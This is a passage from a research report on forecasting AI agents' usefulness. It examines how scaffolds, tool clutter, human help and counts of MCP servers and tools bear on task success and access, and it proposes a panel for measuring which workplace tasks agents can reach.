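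Corral tested a wide range of models, from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o to a September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only two scaffolds, both common loops in environments with standardised tools. A model's reasoning ability, estimated from separate test questions, was the strongest predictor of success and accounted for 41.4% of explained variance. The leaderboard's scaffolds differed far more than Corral's in their tools, prompts and handling of memory. Gundlach and colleagues also adjusted for price before comparing models with scaffolds. Stronger models often cost more, so this adjustment probably removed some of the difference between models. They warn that specialist scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks and that every result is relative to the one generalist scaffold they used as a baseline.

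One explanation for all five comparisons is that a scaffold makes a large difference when the alternative lacks something the task needs, such as a record of earlier reasoning or a suitable search tool. The difference is usually smaller when both scaffolds supply it. In METR's test, every scaffold let the model act, see the result and continue, and in Corral both loops worked with standard tools. The Standard harness, by contrast, withheld earlier reasoning that a model needs to learn a game over many moves.

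Researchers could test this by restoring retained reasoning, web search, a text editor and a written plan, one at a time, to the weaker scaffold in each comparison. If one or two components closed most of the gap, benchmarks could add them and a forecaster would need only one upward correction. If the gap persisted, scaffold design would be a separate source of progress, and the forecaster would need a separate trend for it. Gundlach and colleagues had too little data over time to tell whether scaffolds are improving.

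For software tasks, where p comes from METR's horizons, the most defensible central correction for scaffolds is zero. A high case could add 0.6 to the logit, the same as doubling the horizon once. For an agent with a 4-hour horizon, the correction for stricter human grading lowered the success rate on a one-hour task from 0.77 to 0.55. The high case would raise it to 0.69. Other kinds of work need their own measurements, since a scaffold that barely affects coding may matter a great deal for web research.

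### Measuring whether the gain shrinks as models improve

Stronger models might need less help from their scaffolds. If so, an upward correction that is right today would be too large in two years. A model-by-toolset experiment can measure this by running at least two models with at least two toolsets on the same tasks. In these invented results, both toolsets can reach every task, so the comparison concerns competence alone:

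| Illustrative model | Benchmark toolset | Richer toolset | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 40% | 60% | 20 | 0.81 |
| Newer | 70% | 85% | 15 | 0.89 |

The gain shrinks in percentage points but grows slightly in log-odds. The formula for such an experiment is:

> logit p = θₘ + κₛ + λₘₛ

Here θₘ is the ability of model m with the benchmark toolset, and κₛ is the gain that toolset s gives the oldest model. The interaction λₘₛ is how much more or less the same toolset gives model m. In the example, κ is 0.81 and λ is 0.08. A negative λ for newer models would mean the toolset gives them a smaller gain than it gives the oldest model.

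Estimating an interaction takes a lot of data because the errors of all four success rates add up. Treating the cells as independent, the margin of error for λ would be about ±0.6 with 200 tasks per cell and about ±0.3 with 1,000. Using the same tasks in every cell should narrow this somewhat. To measure access too, researchers could add tasks that are possible only with the richer toolset and report those results separately.

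Starace ran an experiment of this kind, having predicted in advance that the most capable models would depend least on their scaffold. He compared a fit in which each scaffold had the same effect on every model with one that had eight extra terms for interactions. The second fit was much better (p < 0.0001), so scaffold effects do differ between models. But they didn't shrink consistently with capability. Without the spoiled attempts, the gaps between the best and worst scaffold were as follows:

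| Questions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 25 points | 13 points | 3 points |
| Harder | 26 points | 22 points | 28 points |

The gap shrank with capability only on the easier questions. On the harder questions, the planner-actor-rater scaffold clearly beat ReAct for all three Claude models, but its advantages for Gemini and GPT-5.5 were small enough to be due to chance. In METR's preliminary measurements, the better scaffold also varied by model, with Opus 4.5 doing better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching to a specialist scaffold helped some models and hurt others on GAIA, but helped consistently on ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data work.

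Starace's data are a limited guide to the future. The three Claude models differ mainly in tier, so comparing them can't show how results change from one generation to the next. He also turned off every model's reasoning mode, which kept the comparison fair but may have made explicit planning more valuable than it would be for ordinary users.

Davidson and colleagues reported that larger models often gained more from new techniques. Small versions of Toolformer, for example, struggled to learn to use their tools. Because the evidence is mixed, a constant correction in log-odds is a reasonable central assumption here too. This correction raises the predicted success rate at every date without changing the doubling time.

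### When more tools make an agent worse

Adding tools can lower success rates, as *MCPWorld* found on some tasks. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes how tools that work well separately can make an agent less effective together. In its example, a group of agents with a browser and a command line gains an MCP server for GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The agents then have three ways to do any GitHub task, but the three don't share state. Switching to another branch of the code in the browser leaves the command line on the old branch, and permission to use the MCP tool doesn't log the agent in to the website.

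Tools can also crowd a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, because tool descriptions and results usually go there. Microsoft examined 1,470 MCP servers. Most had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256, and one tool's responses averaged about 558,000 tokens, more than GPT-5's 400,000-token window can hold. Microsoft also cites tests in which large numbers of tools lowered some models' performance by up to 85%. These are worst cases, and Microsoft expects newer models to do better.

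Even when everything fits, tools with the same name can cause problems. In the same survey, 32 servers offered a tool named "search", and some scaffolds stop with an error when two tools share a name. Tools can also fail without setting an error flag. GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 of the 5,983 tool results that carried no error flag as reporting an error. An agent that misses such a message may, for example, carry on as if a failed payment had gone through.

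A new connector increases the share of all tasks an agent completes (D) only if the added access outweighs any loss of competence. Suppose an agent can reach 60% of tasks and completes 75% of those, so D is 45%. New connectors raise access to 65%. If the clutter they add lowers competence to 68% across all the tasks it can reach, D falls to 44.2%. For D to rise, competence must stay above about 69.2%.

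A better scaffold can keep much of the clutter out of the context window. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual method, where the model calls tools one at a time and reads each result, with one where the model writes a short program that calls the tools. The program runs outside the context window and returns only the final result. On 34 tasks using ten MCP servers and three OpenAI models, the program method consistently used fewer tokens, less time and fewer turns. The token savings grew with the number of servers. Other models graded the two methods' work as similar in quality in most settings.

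The exceptions were some of the tasks that needed three servers. A program has to anticipate every contingency, and some programs left out a conditional branch, an omission that an agent working step by step could have recovered from. Step-by-step calling also suited open-ended reading and summarising, where each result affects what to look for next. Only four tasks needed three servers, and the models tested are no longer current, so these results are better evidence that the trade-off exists than of its size.

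A benchmark with a small toolset can understate how much a deployed agent has access to. It can also overstate how competent the agent will be, because it leaves out the irrelevant tools that make tasks harder in deployment. Estimates of p should therefore come from agents that have all the tools users will connect, including those irrelevant to the task.

### Evidence from work with human help

Human help is the hardest addition to put into a benchmark, and METR's scaffold test shows why it could matter. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, such as saving its changes to the project. A user could normally accept that offer, but the test had no user. METR points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, so an autonomous test may miss much of what those scaffolds are good at.

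Ríos-García and colleagues tested an extreme form of help by giving agents part of an earlier successful run before they started. In a domain with a well-defined procedure, agents needed only one or two correct steps to outperform the unaided agent. In tasks such as identifying a molecule from its spectra, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. An occasional hint from a clerk may therefore improve performance a lot on routine work but very little on difficult investigations.

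Two studies of real software work include human help, and both use language models to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. For each person and day, it divided the estimated time without AI by the time the person spent working with the agent. It counted every ten-minute period in which the person typed at least one message as working time. The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

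Epoch AI adapted the method to merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers accepted, in Codex's own public code. Three models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to make each change without AI. Among 41 core contributors, the share of working days with more than 24 hours' worth of output rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. The 2% was only two days out of 101, and the share stayed at 1% or less for the rest of 2025.

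Neither study measures productivity directly, and both describe their results as upper bounds. With an agent available, people take on work they would otherwise have skipped. One METR employee would not have done 3.5 of 8 sampled changes without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time. The estimates are also rough. METR could check its judge against only 34 human estimates, most of which were lower than the judge's. For the typical change in Epoch AI's study, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. A speedup on part of a day's work is also smaller when averaged over the whole day. In METR's example, someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive overall.

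Selection is a more serious problem for forecasts based on these results, because staff chose which tasks to delegate and Epoch AI's data contain only changes that the project accepted. Suppose staff delegate half of their tasks, and the agent succeeds on 80% of those but would succeed on only 30% of the rest. The transcripts would show an 80% success rate, but the rate across all tasks would be 55%. The people studied are also unusual because their job is to evaluate AI systems or build a coding agent.

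These studies show that skilled people working with agents can produce much more than the agents' autonomous scores might suggest, but they don't give a value for p. A firm could estimate p by randomly assigning a sample of requests either to the agent alone or to the agent with a clerk who may spend up to five minutes on each. The difference in log-odds between the two success rates is the correction for that amount of help. The firm should also record how many minutes the clerk used, because an agent that needs five minutes of attention on a request the clerk could handle alone in six saves only one minute.

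## Counting tools and integrations

Scaffolds, stricter judges and human help all change the success rate p. Access, the other term in the formula, has no established measure comparable to METR's time horizon. The closest available trend is the number of tools that developers publish for agents. Stein's study for the UK AI Security Institute provides detailed monthly data on this number.

### How Stein built the series

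Stein collected 73,338 candidates by searching GitHub for repositories that mention "mcp server" and adding entries from Smithery, a marketplace for MCP servers. Stein then removed duplicates and any repository without a star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to separate real servers from lists and documentation. Keeping only servers whose documentation described their tools left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. Stein calls these servers verified, but nobody launched them, so the number that run is unknown.

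| Stein's series | Start | February 2026 | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published tools | 4,888 (January 2025) | 177,436 | Tools described in public documentation |
| Monthly downloads | 0.08 million (January 2025) | 14 million | Installations of server packages |
| Action tools' share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% | Installations, each counted once for every tool on the server |
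| New servers built with AI help | 6% (January 2025) | 62% | Servers with visible traces of an AI coding tool in their first month |

The first series dates every tool by when its server was created. For servers created before October 2025, the tool descriptions come from that October. If a developer created a server with two tools in January and added ten more over the summer, all twelve count from January, which makes the early figures too high and growth too low. Servers deleted before October are missing from the series, which makes the early figures too low and growth too high. The published data don't show which error is larger.

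### What a download records

Monthly downloads rose about 175-fold, far more than the number of tools. The download figures come from npm and PyPI, the public registries from which JavaScript and Python programmers install packages. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to packages in these registries.

Downloads count installations rather than tool calls. A developer who sets up a coding agent on a fresh virtual machine every morning may add a download each time, while an office that installs a server once and calls it 10,000 times adds only one. Stein cautions that the figures may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

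Download figures omit hosted connectors, because switching on a ready-made connector in claude.ai or using a server that runs on its provider's computers requires no download. This gap is probably growing. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) reports two complete counts of the protocol's official public directory, taken 39 days apart. Servers available only as hosted services rose from 42.6% of the total in July 2026 to 49.7% in August. A company's private connectors to its own ledger or customer records appear in neither the directory nor the download figures, although they may matter most to its agents.

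The third series sorts tools by whether they read data (perception), analyse it (reasoning) or change something outside the agent (action). Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in 16 months (an accompanying blog post by Stein starts from 24%). Because Stein counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, servers with more tools have more influence on this share. Suppose 1,000 people install a browser server with 18 action tools and two perception tools, and another 1,000 install a search server with one perception tool. Action tools then make up 86% of the total, regardless of which tools their agents use.

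Thirteen servers account for 79.3% of npm downloads, so a wrong label on one popular server could shift the whole series. When Stein asked people to label samples independently, they agreed with the language model on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action in 81% of cases. The rise in action tools is large enough that many such errors would not erase it. The rise in general-purpose servers, which give agents access to a wide environment such as a browser or a whole computer, is smaller and less certain. Their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50%, but people agreed with the model on only 72% of those labels.

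If the smaller trend is real, it would not show up in a count of published tools, because general-purpose servers stayed at about 21% of all published servers throughout. The rise in action tools is also weak evidence about office work, since software and IT servers account for 90% of downloads. Editing a file on a developer's laptop and paying a supplier both count as actions in this classification.

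### Tools that AI helped to write

The fourth series shows that tools have become much easier to make. Stein searched the first month of each repository for a coding agent's signature, configuration file, automated account or name. The share of new servers with such traces rose from 6% to 62% in 13 months, and Claude Code left the traces in 69% of the AI-assisted servers.

The true level is probably higher. A commercial detector of AI-written text flagged the documentation of 85 servers in a sample of 197, and Stein's method caught only 24 of those 85. Some of the rise could come from developers switching to agents that sign their work automatically.

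AI-assisted servers list about 11.7 tools each, compared with 8.1 for the rest. If a developer can add a tool with one prompt, an extra tool is weaker evidence that anyone needed it. Stein also points out that agents may begin to write their own tools whenever a task needs one. The count of public tools could then stall while agents kept gaining access to more tools.

### Why 36 times the tools is not 36 times the access

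The number of published tools rose 36-fold between January 2025 and February 2026. Access is a share of work and can't exceed 100%, so it could have risen 36-fold only if it started below 2.8%.

Starting Stein's series in January 2025 exaggerates the growth, because MCP was only two months old then. Agents already used tools through custom connections, which the series leaves out. A developer who rewrote one of those connections as an MCP server added to the count without giving any agent access to something new.

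Many tools also do the same thing. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) presents MCPacific, a map of 1,328,233 tools from public source code. It sorts 953,172 of these into 58,915 capabilities, which are groups of tools that perform the same operation on the same kind of resource. Each capability has about 16 tools on average. One contains 18 tools for sending an email through Gmail, and an agent with one of them gains no access from the other 17. By the paper's count, 1.5% of tools have no alternative, while 74.1% have 20 or more. The sorting is imperfect. In a sample of 200 tools, a language model judged 87% to be in the right group, and it considered 85% of pairs from the same group comparable.

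Afsar found no near-duplicates by different developers among 2,766 tools, which seems to contradict this. But Afsar compared the wording of names and descriptions, and two Gmail tools can describe the same operation in different words. The sample was also small. If a tool had 20 alternatives among 953,172 tools, a random sample of 2,766 would include at least one of them only about 6% of the time.

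Other tools wrap an interface that an agent could already use by writing code. As Stein's Google Drive example showed, a code tool with the right access tokens can replace a dedicated tool. The number of servers that can execute payments grew from 47 to 1,578 over the same 13 months, but an agent that can run code and holds the company's key to a payment service can pay a supplier without any of them. If the agent has no key, installing a payment server doesn't help. A dedicated tool may still make the agent more reliable, but it doesn't give the agent new access.

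In a hypothetical case that combines these effects, a finance office needs ten operations in outside systems. In January, published tools cover four of them, and the office's agent can perform three more by writing code. A year later, there are 36 times as many tools, and they cover nine of the ten operations. The agent could already perform three of the five newly covered operations with code, and the manager refuses permission for one of the other two. The agent can now perform eight operations instead of seven.

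### Three counts that don't form a trend

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, counted servers on six marketplaces in the summer of 2025. Their total, Stein's and MCPacific's look like three points on a steep curve:

| Study | Sources | Entries before filtering | Servers kept | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, summer 2025 | 6 marketplaces | 16,950 | 8,060 | Not counted |
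| Stein, February 2026 | GitHub and Smithery | 73,338 | 19,388 | 177,436 |
| Tang and colleagues, October 2026 | 17 marketplaces | 414,733 | 124,267 | 1,328,233 |

MCPacific has 7.5 times as many tools as Stein's dataset, which is about eight months older. If the difference were all growth, the number of tools would have doubled every 2.8 months, close to the 2.5 months in Stein's own series. A forecaster could easily mistake this match for confirmation of Stein's growth rate.

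The two studies, however, counted different things. Tang and colleagues included servers with no stars, searched many more marketplaces, several of them Chinese, and extracted tools from source code instead of documentation. They found tools in 5.7 times as many servers as Stein did, and they found about 12 tools per server, compared with Stein's nine. Some of the difference must be real growth, but the totals don't show how much.

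Counts from a single summer can differ just as widely. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports 67,057 servers for late June and early July 2025, more than eight times the number that Guo and colleagues accepted as valid a few weeks later.

### Is most of it software work?

Stein puts 67% of tools in software and IT, while Tang and colleagues report that 85% serve domains other than software development. The studies disagree mainly because they draw their categories differently. Stein used 12 broad groups of O\*NET tasks, one of which covers designing, implementing and maintaining all kinds of IT systems. Tang and colleagues merged the marketplaces' own categories into 18 domains. Software development is the largest at 15.0%, but infrastructure (11.3%), artificial intelligence, data, security, the web and tooling are separate domains. A tool that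 queries a database would probably count as IT work for Stein and as data for Tang and colleagues.

Regrouping the domains removes much of the gap. Tang and colleagues classify by domain the 21,070 capabilities they compared across projects. Software development accounts for 13% of these, and all seven technical domains together account for 51%. The rest of the gap could come from the different sources and dates, or from counting capabilities rather than tools.

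The 85% figure is therefore not evidence that agents have moved out of technical work. Measuring a trend by domain requires using the same categories at both dates or matching tools to individual tasks, as Cohere did with a larger corpus than Stein's.

Neither breakdown can supply the formula's weights, w, because shares of tools differ greatly from shares of work. Stein estimates that computer and mathematical occupations employ 1.8% of the world's workers but have 65.8% of the tools, while office and administrative occupations employ 4.8% of workers and have 2.9% of the tools.

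### Listings that lead nowhere

Guo and colleagues discarded 8,890 of the 16,950 servers they found, or 52.4%, as invalid or of little value. Their rules excluded empty placeholders, unmodified copies of other projects, templates, and projects not changed in the past 12 months. On MCP Market, one of the largest marketplaces, only 26.4% of listings passed. In a manual check of 500 entries, the filter was 93.5% accurate at detecting invalid servers.

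They also report that 21.9% of the servers they kept had been inactive for more than a year, although their own rule should have removed those. Inactivity is weak evidence in any case, because a small currency converter may need no changes for years, and a project with daily changes may not run.

Afsar tested this by drawing 400 servers at random from the official directory and trying to start each one. The sample included only active servers that run on the user's own computer and install through npm. Of the 400, 195 (48.8%) completed the opening exchange of messages that every MCP connection requires. Another 150 failed, 53 needed credentials, and two packages were no longer available. A firm with the right accounts could presumably use many of the 53, so up to 62% may be usable. Afsar tried each server only once, so some failures may have been temporary. Among 24 well-known servers picked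 by hand, 16 started, so studies of popular servers overstate the share of all servers that work.

Hosted servers are no more reliable. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026), only 76 of 179 listed addresses accepted a connection. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 193 of 464 servers found on the open internet were unreachable about three days later. Many of those ran on shared hosting platforms used for temporary projects, so official connectors from large companies probably disappear much less often.

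The number of working servers grows at the same rate as the total count if a constant share of those counted are dead. But if servers tend to stop working as they age, a cumulative count increasingly overstates how many still work.

Dead servers reduce the number of available capabilities less than the number of working tools, because a capability remains available as long as one of its tools works. Tang and colleagues found only one tool for 24.8% of capabilities. If 51% of all tools were dead, in line with Afsar's sample, about 13% of all capabilities would be lost because their only tool was dead. Some capabilities with two or three tools would also be lost, but almost all of those with 20 would remain available if tools fail independently. The 13% may be slightly too high, since projects behind single-tool capabilities were more likely to have changed in the past 90 days (47.5% compared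 with 39.3%).

### Finding the right tool

An agent also has to pick the right tool from those it has. Tang and colleagues tested whether sorting tools by function helps, using 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of requests that need several tools. The model received either a flat list of tools or the same tools arranged in a tree. With the tree, it chose the relevant branches and then selected tools from them. An answer passed if it covered at least 75% of the expected claims.

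| Model | Tools offered | Flat list | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Original | 61% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Original | 67% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 66% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | Original | 58% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Original plus 30 random tools | 64% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Original plus 50 random tools | 54% | 66% |

The tree helped all four models with the original tools, by five points on average. Tang and colleagues conclude that the tree becomes more useful as the list grows, but their evidence comes from one model and is uneven. The tree gave no advantage with 30 extra tools and a 12-point advantage with 50. With the flat list, the pass rate rose from 61% to 64% when the researchers added 30 irrelevant tools, which suggests that chance can change the pass rate by at least a few points. If we treat the two conditions as independent, even a nine-point difference on 100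 tasks could be due to chance.

The original lists averaged about 15 tools per task, so adding 50 made them roughly four times as long. Luna's drop from 61% to 54% with the flat list fits the earlier evidence that clutter lowers competence. The tree may prevent some of that loss, but it doesn't expand access, because both conditions offered the same tools.

### Cleaning a count

A forecaster who wants a usable trend can build one from repeated snapshots in five steps.

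1. Choose the sources at the start and keep them for the whole series. Marketplaces overlap surprisingly little. In *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), three large ones had only 862 servers in common, and 3,494 appeared only on MCP.so. Adding MCP.so to a series based on the other two would create 3,494 "new" servers overnight. If a new source becomes too important to leave out, start a second series alongside the first.

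2. Remove duplicates by project and then by function. Tang and colleagues' 368,754 valid listings came from only 124,267 projects, so the first pass alone removes two thirds. For the second, group tools that perform the same operation and count the groups.

3. Test that servers respond. A random sample of 400 gives the working share to within about five percentage points. Retry failures on another day, use test accounts where servers need credentials, and record "needs credentials" separately from "does not start".

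4. Date each capability from the first working tool that provided it. A project's version history shows when a developer added a tool, which may be long after the server's creation. For a forecast about typical office agents, use the date when a mainstream product offered the capability.

5. Save every snapshot and record removals. As Afsar notes, nobody can reconstruct a past state of the directory afterwards. Hosted servers come and go, so treat one as removed only after it has failed several checks in a row.

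These invented figures show how much the steps can change an apparent trend:

| Illustrative count | January | A year later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All listings | 10,000 | 60,000 | 6.0 times |
| Listings from the original sources | 10,000 | 40,000 | 4.0 times |
| Unique servers | 6,000 | 18,000 | 3.0 times |
| Servers that respond | 4,200 | 9,000 | 2.1 times |
| Distinct capabilities that work | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 times |

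Only the last row counts operations that some agent could newly perform through a published tool. Whether the finance office's agent gains any of the 1,000 additional capabilities depends on which ones its work requires, which it already had through code or a browser, and which its manager permits.

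## Measuring access

A published tool gives an office's agent access to a task only after several further steps. Someone has to connect the tool, and an administrator has to authorise the agent to read the records the task needs and, for many tasks, to change them. The call then has to work, at a cost the office will accept. Some requests drop out at each step, as in this invented office:

| Illustrative step | Requests remaining | Share of previous step |
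|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | |
| A suitable tool exists | 800 | 80% |
| The office has connected it | 600 | 75% |
| The agent may read what it needs | 540 | 90% |
| The agent may change what it needs to | 300 | 56% |
| The call works | 270 | 90% |
| The cost is acceptable | 243 | 90% |

Access is 24%, even though more than half of the requests that reach each step pass it. The percentages multiply exactly because each is a share of the requests that passed the step before. If a forecaster had measured each step as a share of all requests, multiplying the results would be right only if failures at different steps were independent.

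New tools would help this office very little. If developers built tools for half of the 200 requests that have none, and those requests passed the later steps at the same rates as the others, access would rise by three percentage points. Access would rise to 44% if the manager let the agent change records wherever it can already read them.

The last two steps are easy to confuse with competence. A failed call counts as a failure of access if the server is down or a password has expired, and as a failure of competence if the agent used the wrong invoice number. The cost per completed task also depends on competence. Suppose one attempt costs $3 and a clerk would do the task for $5. An agent that succeeds half the time costs $6 per completed task, while one that succeeds three quarters of the time costs $4. Comparing the cost of a single attempt with the clerk's cost avoids counting a better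 model as wider access.

### How much work published tools cover

The most detailed data on the first step come from the Agentic Task Ecosystem, a dataset Cohere released in September 2026. It contains 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers, which Cohere collected from seven public directories in May. For each tool, Cohere found the closest task statement in the O\*NET catalogue and asked a language model whether the tool carries out that task from end to end. A tool fails this test if it only informs the person doing the task, or if it handles one step of a process that a person still coordinates.

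Only 2.6% of the tools, about 18,000, passed. They match 1,380 task statements, about 15% of those that software could perform. The 15% measures task coverage, the share of tasks on a fixed list that have at least one suitable tool. The 2.6% can't be used as the value for access in the formula because it is a share of tools, not of work.

Coverage varies widely between occupations. Graphic designers have tools for 11 of the 15 tasks in their job that software could perform, and more than a thousand tools match a single statement about generating images. Of the 923 occupations, 419 have no tools. Coverage doesn't show which part of a job the tools reach. Tools tend to do the more specialised tasks in healthcare and computing jobs, and the more routine ones in legal, sales and production jobs. The covered tasks may therefore differ from the rest of the job in how much working time they take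 and how often agents succeed at them.

The strict rule understates what an agent can do with several tools together. Cohere sorted the unmatched tools into 1,136 categories of work, and 693 of these cover work smaller than an O\*NET task. One tool might find an invoice, another edit the supplier's record and a third release the payment. An agent with all three could settle a dispute, although each tool alone would probably fail Cohere's test.

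General-purpose tools are an even larger omission. Cohere compared each tool only with its closest task statement, so a browser that opens hundreds of web applications would count for one task at most. An agent with a browser and a login may still be able to do work in an occupation with no matched tools. Stein's method can't show what people do with such tools either. Stein suggests instead tracking published "skills", written workflows that apply general tools to a particular kind of work.

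Public directories also leave out the servers that companies build for their own systems. Cohere expects many of these to handle the kind of back-office processes O\*NET describes, so it calls 2.6% a floor. The argument better supports treating the 1,380 matched tasks as a floor, because adding private servers could only increase that count. Adding them would raise the 2.6% only if private tools passed the test more often than public ones. Neither figure is a floor for access, since an office may not have connected the tool or authorised its agent to use it.

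### Why two counts of covered tasks give no trend

Stein's data from February 2026 include at least one tool for 2,060 O\*NET tasks, or 11% of the 18,796 tasks in that study. Three months later, Cohere collected almost four times as many tools but matched only 1,380 tasks, or 15% of the smaller number that software could perform. Because the percentages are based on different totals, coverage appears to fall by a third when measured in tasks but rise by about a third when measured as a percentage.

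Neither change is a trend, because the two studies searched different sources and matched tools to tasks differently. Stein had a language model assign each tool to a broad group of tasks, then to a narrower group and finally to one task. This process didn't check whether the tool could complete the task, so a tool that only reads a calendar could count towards a scheduling task. Stein considers the assignments to individual tasks less reliable and bases the main results on the broad groups.

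A valid comparison would apply Cohere's test to both sets of tools and include only the sources that both studies searched. Cohere has released its dataset and Stein offers the other dataset on request, so other researchers could make this comparison now.

### What organisations allow agents to do

Evidence on the later steps comes from studies of agents in use. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents. Stein's figure that 68% allow at most ten steps before a human intervenes comes from this survey. The main results cover only the 86 respondents with systems in production or pilot use, and only 60 of them answered the question about steps. Even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and this sample wasn't random because the researchers recruited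 through conferences, an online course and professional networks.

A limit on steps also restricts an agent's autonomy more than its access. An agent that must stop after ten steps can still finish a task if a person tells it to continue.

The interviews are more informative about permissions. One team's agent investigates faults in live systems and writes reports for engineers, but it can't change the systems. Another team gives its agent the same permissions as the employee using it. Teams whose agents can change systems often make them work in an isolated copy first, where software checks the changes before they reach the live system. In five of the 20 cases, older systems were hard to connect under existing security and compliance rules, which limited what the agent could do or where the team could deploy it.

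Cost seems to be a smaller obstacle, at least for skilled work. Teams told Pan and colleagues that running costs were negligible compared with the pay of the doctors or senior engineers who would otherwise do the work. Exceptions included an infrastructure team whose volume of requests made the leading models too expensive. That team adapted an openly available model to run on the company's own processors.

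Many of these restrictions exist because teams don't yet trust their agents to be reliable. If teams trust better models more, gains in competence could later lead them to widen access, and a forecast that treats competence and access as unrelated would miss this. None of the 20 cases shows how long access takes to widen after competence improves.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that trust also grows without a new model. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and the growth was smooth across model releases. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Some of that difference may come from selection, because people who distrusted the agent from the start may have stopped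 using it before their 750th session.

Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its API. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The 73% is an upper bound, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Agents may have write permission far more often than that, since people can undo changes such as file edits.

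These percentages can't measure access because they cover only calls that agents made. If an office never gave its agent a login for the payment system, the office's payments don't appear in the data. Software engineering also accounts for nearly half of the calls, and 200 file edits in one job count as 200 calls.

In the same study's sample of half a million completed Claude Code turns, 12% of the stops the agent initiated were to request missing credentials, tokens or access. This figure is a share of stops, not tasks, and a user can often supply a password within seconds. It also leaves out work that people never delegated because they knew the agent lacked the access to do it.

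Data on supervision go out of date quickly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts, and in August the company began replacing approval of each action with an automated check as the default on several plans. If a task requires human approval, the agent has access to it when the forecast allows staff to approve actions, but does not have access when the forecast allows no human help.

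### Internal connectors

Developers of AI products have some data on connections to company systems. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that roughly one in four enterprises had not turned on connectors to company data. The other three quarters may still have given AI very little access, since a firm that connects one shared drive counts the same as one that connects its ledger, mailbox and customer records.

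OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports the share of active users at business customers who use plugins each week. Plugins can connect an agent to company data, tools and actions. When firms are ranked by how much text OpenAI's models generate per active user, the share is 21% at the top 10% of firms and 9% at firms in the middle of the ranking. Among OpenAI's own employees, it is 95%.

All these firms can buy the same models, so the differences must come from something else, which could be permissions, training or the kind of work people do. Plugin use measures adoption as well as access, because an employee may have a working connection to the ledger and never use it. Some plugins may also contain only instructions and connect to nothing. The 95% at OpenAI shows that near-universal weekly use is possible at a company that makes the product, but it is weak evidence about the level an ordinary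 firm will reach.

A usable estimate of access has to measure the same tasks at every step. Multiplying the 15% task coverage by the 75% of enterprises with connectors turned on gives 11%, but the 75% is a share of firms, not tasks. Nobody knows whether those firms have connected the tools that Cohere matched.

### A panel of tasks

No published dataset measures which work tasks deployed agents can reach. Such a dataset would have to start from the work organisations need done, then check whether their agents can reach it. Since access depends on the workplace, each entry would be a task at a particular organisation, such as correcting a supplier's bank details at one named firm. The dataset would cover private servers and general-purpose tools, because a task counts whether the agent reaches it through a public connector, the firm's own code or a browser.

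The panel needs a fixed list of tasks that represents all the work in the forecast. If researchers select tasks with probability proportional to the staff time they take, each selected task can count equally. They should include tasks that nobody has tried to give an agent, since a list taken from usage records would exclude much of the work that agents can't reach. Every quarter, they would check five fields:

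| Field | What to record | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Dedicated connector, code with a key, browser with a login, or none | The organisation's IT staff |
| Authorisation | Whether the agent's account can open every system the task needs | Administrators or identity providers |
| Write permission | Whether the account can make the required change, and who must approve it | Administrators of the ledger, mailbox or other system |
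| Call success | Whether a correct request works, with a retry on another day | An independent tester |
| Cost | The price of one attempt and the cost of staff doing the same task | Model developers' bills and the employer's payroll |

A task passes only if the agent can complete every required operation in every system. If there are several routes, the tester should record each one, since a browser may still be available after a connector breaks.

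The tester should send a prepared request through the agent's own account rather than ask the agent to do the task, so that a failure can't come from the model choosing the wrong tool. Write permission is harder to test safely. For a customer database, the tester could create a dummy record and delete it. For payments, the organisation might allow a transfer of one penny between two of its own accounts. A simulated payment system would be less useful because its permissions may differ from the live system's.

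Some potential suppliers already publish related data. Okta, which manages employees' logins for other companies, has analysed anonymised sign-on records for more than 100 AI products. Those records show which products organisations use. The panel would also need to know which systems an agent's account can open and what it can change in them. An identity provider such as Okta may hold only part of that information.

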